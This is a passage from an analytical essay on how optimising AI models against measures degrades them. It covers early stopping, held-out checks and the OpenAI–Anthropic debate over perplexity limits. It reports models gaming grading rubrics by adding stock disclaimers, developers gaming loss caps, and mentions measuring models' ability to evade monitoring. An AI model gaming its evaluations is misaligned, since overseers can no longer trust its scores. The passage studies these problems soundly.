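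A developer who can't afford a better measure can optimise less hard for the one it has. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak judge, the model's score on HealthBench, an outside test with guides written by people, peaked at step 200. By step 450 the score had lost a quarter of its gain. Stopping at the peak would have kept the whole gain and saved more than half the computation.

Deciding when to stop training was difficult because the training score was still rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal in the model's own probabilities. They gave the model the scoring guide and collected its answers, then calculated the probability the same model assigned to those answers without the guide. As this probability approaches the probability with the guide, the model is learning to answer as though it had the guide. In all four main runs, the signal closely tracked the panel's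 score and peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. It needs no outside judge, so it takes few resources to compute.

But the signal depends on the guide, so it misses whatever the guide omits. With the strong judge, both the signal and the panel's guide-based score kept improving to the end of training, even though the panel preferred the original model when judging without the guide. Stopping early by this signal would not have prevented that loss.

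Developers can also penalise a model for drifting from its original behaviour, but in Gao and colleagues' experiment this worked no better than stopping training early. The penalty reduces optimisation but doesn't correct the measure.

A check is more informative when the developer leaves a quality out of training and measures it only afterwards, because the model has had no chance to learn what the check rewards. The panel's judgement without a guide was a check of this kind, and it revealed a loss that did not appear in either the training judge's scores or the panel's guide-based score. The survey of users' experiences served the same purpose in Stray and colleagues' trial. None of the rankings used its answers, and it revealed a downside that neither viewing time nor polarisation would have shown.

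A held-back check loses its value with use. If a developer trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one that does best on the check, it has selected for performance on the check, even though no version was trained on it.

### A yardstick for pacing AI

In late 2026, AI companies were debating how to choose a measure before anyone had optimised against it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders wanted developers to agree on successive limits to how capable AI may become, with safeguards in place before each increase. Such limits require a measure of capability, and in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity.

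Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, while a probability of one eighth gives a perplexity of 8. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the loss. Raschka (2026) notes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that OpenAI's figures come from code that the models had not seen in training.

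Pachocki argues that new and surprising abilities come mainly from better prediction. He expects further "transformative capabilities" when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, and writes that "we may not be testing for them today". This is a serious argument for a broad measure, because a benchmark covers only the abilities somebody thought to test, whereas almost any ability might help a model predict some piece of text. He proposes that developers commit to not crossing a common limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

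Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

Loss misses what models learn in later training. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general capability scale. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. OpenAI's own graph supports Kaplan on this point. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

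Loss is also, in Kaplan's words, "easy to game or Goodhart". Under a limit, developers would want a bad score, and doing badly on purpose is usually easier than doing well. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives some of the correct tokens a probability of zero. An auditor would spot that trick but might miss a subtler one.

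Scores are hard to compare even when developers are honest. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of one eighth. One treats the word as a single token and has a perplexity of 8 on it. The other splits it into three tokens, gives each a probability of one half, and has a perplexity of 2. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive limit would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit.

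Kaplan's remaining objection is that developers would move their effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit does not cover. He thinks this may be more dangerous, and reports evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. This is Holmström and Milgrom's problem in reverse, since capping a measured activity pushes effort towards uncapped ones. If Kaplan is right, the limit would encourage the kind of training that Acemoglu blames for cheating and flattery.

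Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than their exchange suggests. Pachocki had proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and had himself acknowledged as a weakness that perplexity does not account for later training. Kaplan considers loss a much better measure than total computing power, and wants to add measures of finished models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. They differ mainly over how much perplexity could do by itself, and Kaplan has the better evidence on that point.

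A limit that companies can partly evade may still be worth having. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that openly available models with the same perplexity have improved about half as fast as the best openly available models overall. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it is, especially if a cap meant companies could improve their models only through later training. Larsen and colleagues favour a limit despite its faults, because they expect others to notice blatant gaming and amend the standard. They also warn that companies could stockpile better training methods while the limit held, then improve their models rapidly when it was lifted. Nobody has yet had to work under such a limit, so these effects are all forecasts.

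### Qualities that change when someone scores them

Anyone who adds a measure assumes that the quality being measured stays the same once someone starts scoring it. This is true of some qualities. A surgeon's handwashing, for example, protects patients equally whether she does it out of conscience or because the hospital checks.

Other qualities matter partly as signs of something else. For example, a warning in a medical answer is useful when it means that the case is risky. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that a model can satisfy a guide's safety items by adding stock disclaimers. If it adds them to every answer, its score rises, but the warnings no longer help readers tell which cases are risky.

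Some goods may also be destroyed by any measure that rewards them. Suppose a support agent rings a customer back because she is worried about him. If the desk awards points for such calls, customers will get more of them, but each call will be weaker evidence that anyone was worried. Counting the calls more accurately wouldn't help. This is an argument rather than a finding, and it probably applies to few of the things people want from a support desk. It matters more in teaching, nursing or friendship, where people often care about the motive. The agent's own motive may also change, through what Nguyen calls value capture.

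For most qualities, once a deployer adds a measure to its targets, people and models can game it, and it stops being an independent check on the other targets. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result on updating a proxy supports changing the targets as conditions change, but whoever changes them still has to see what is being neglected. A support desk could keep some of its call-back survey questions out of everyone's targets and change them each month. Staff would find it hard to prepare for those questions, but managers would also find it harder to compare one month with the next.
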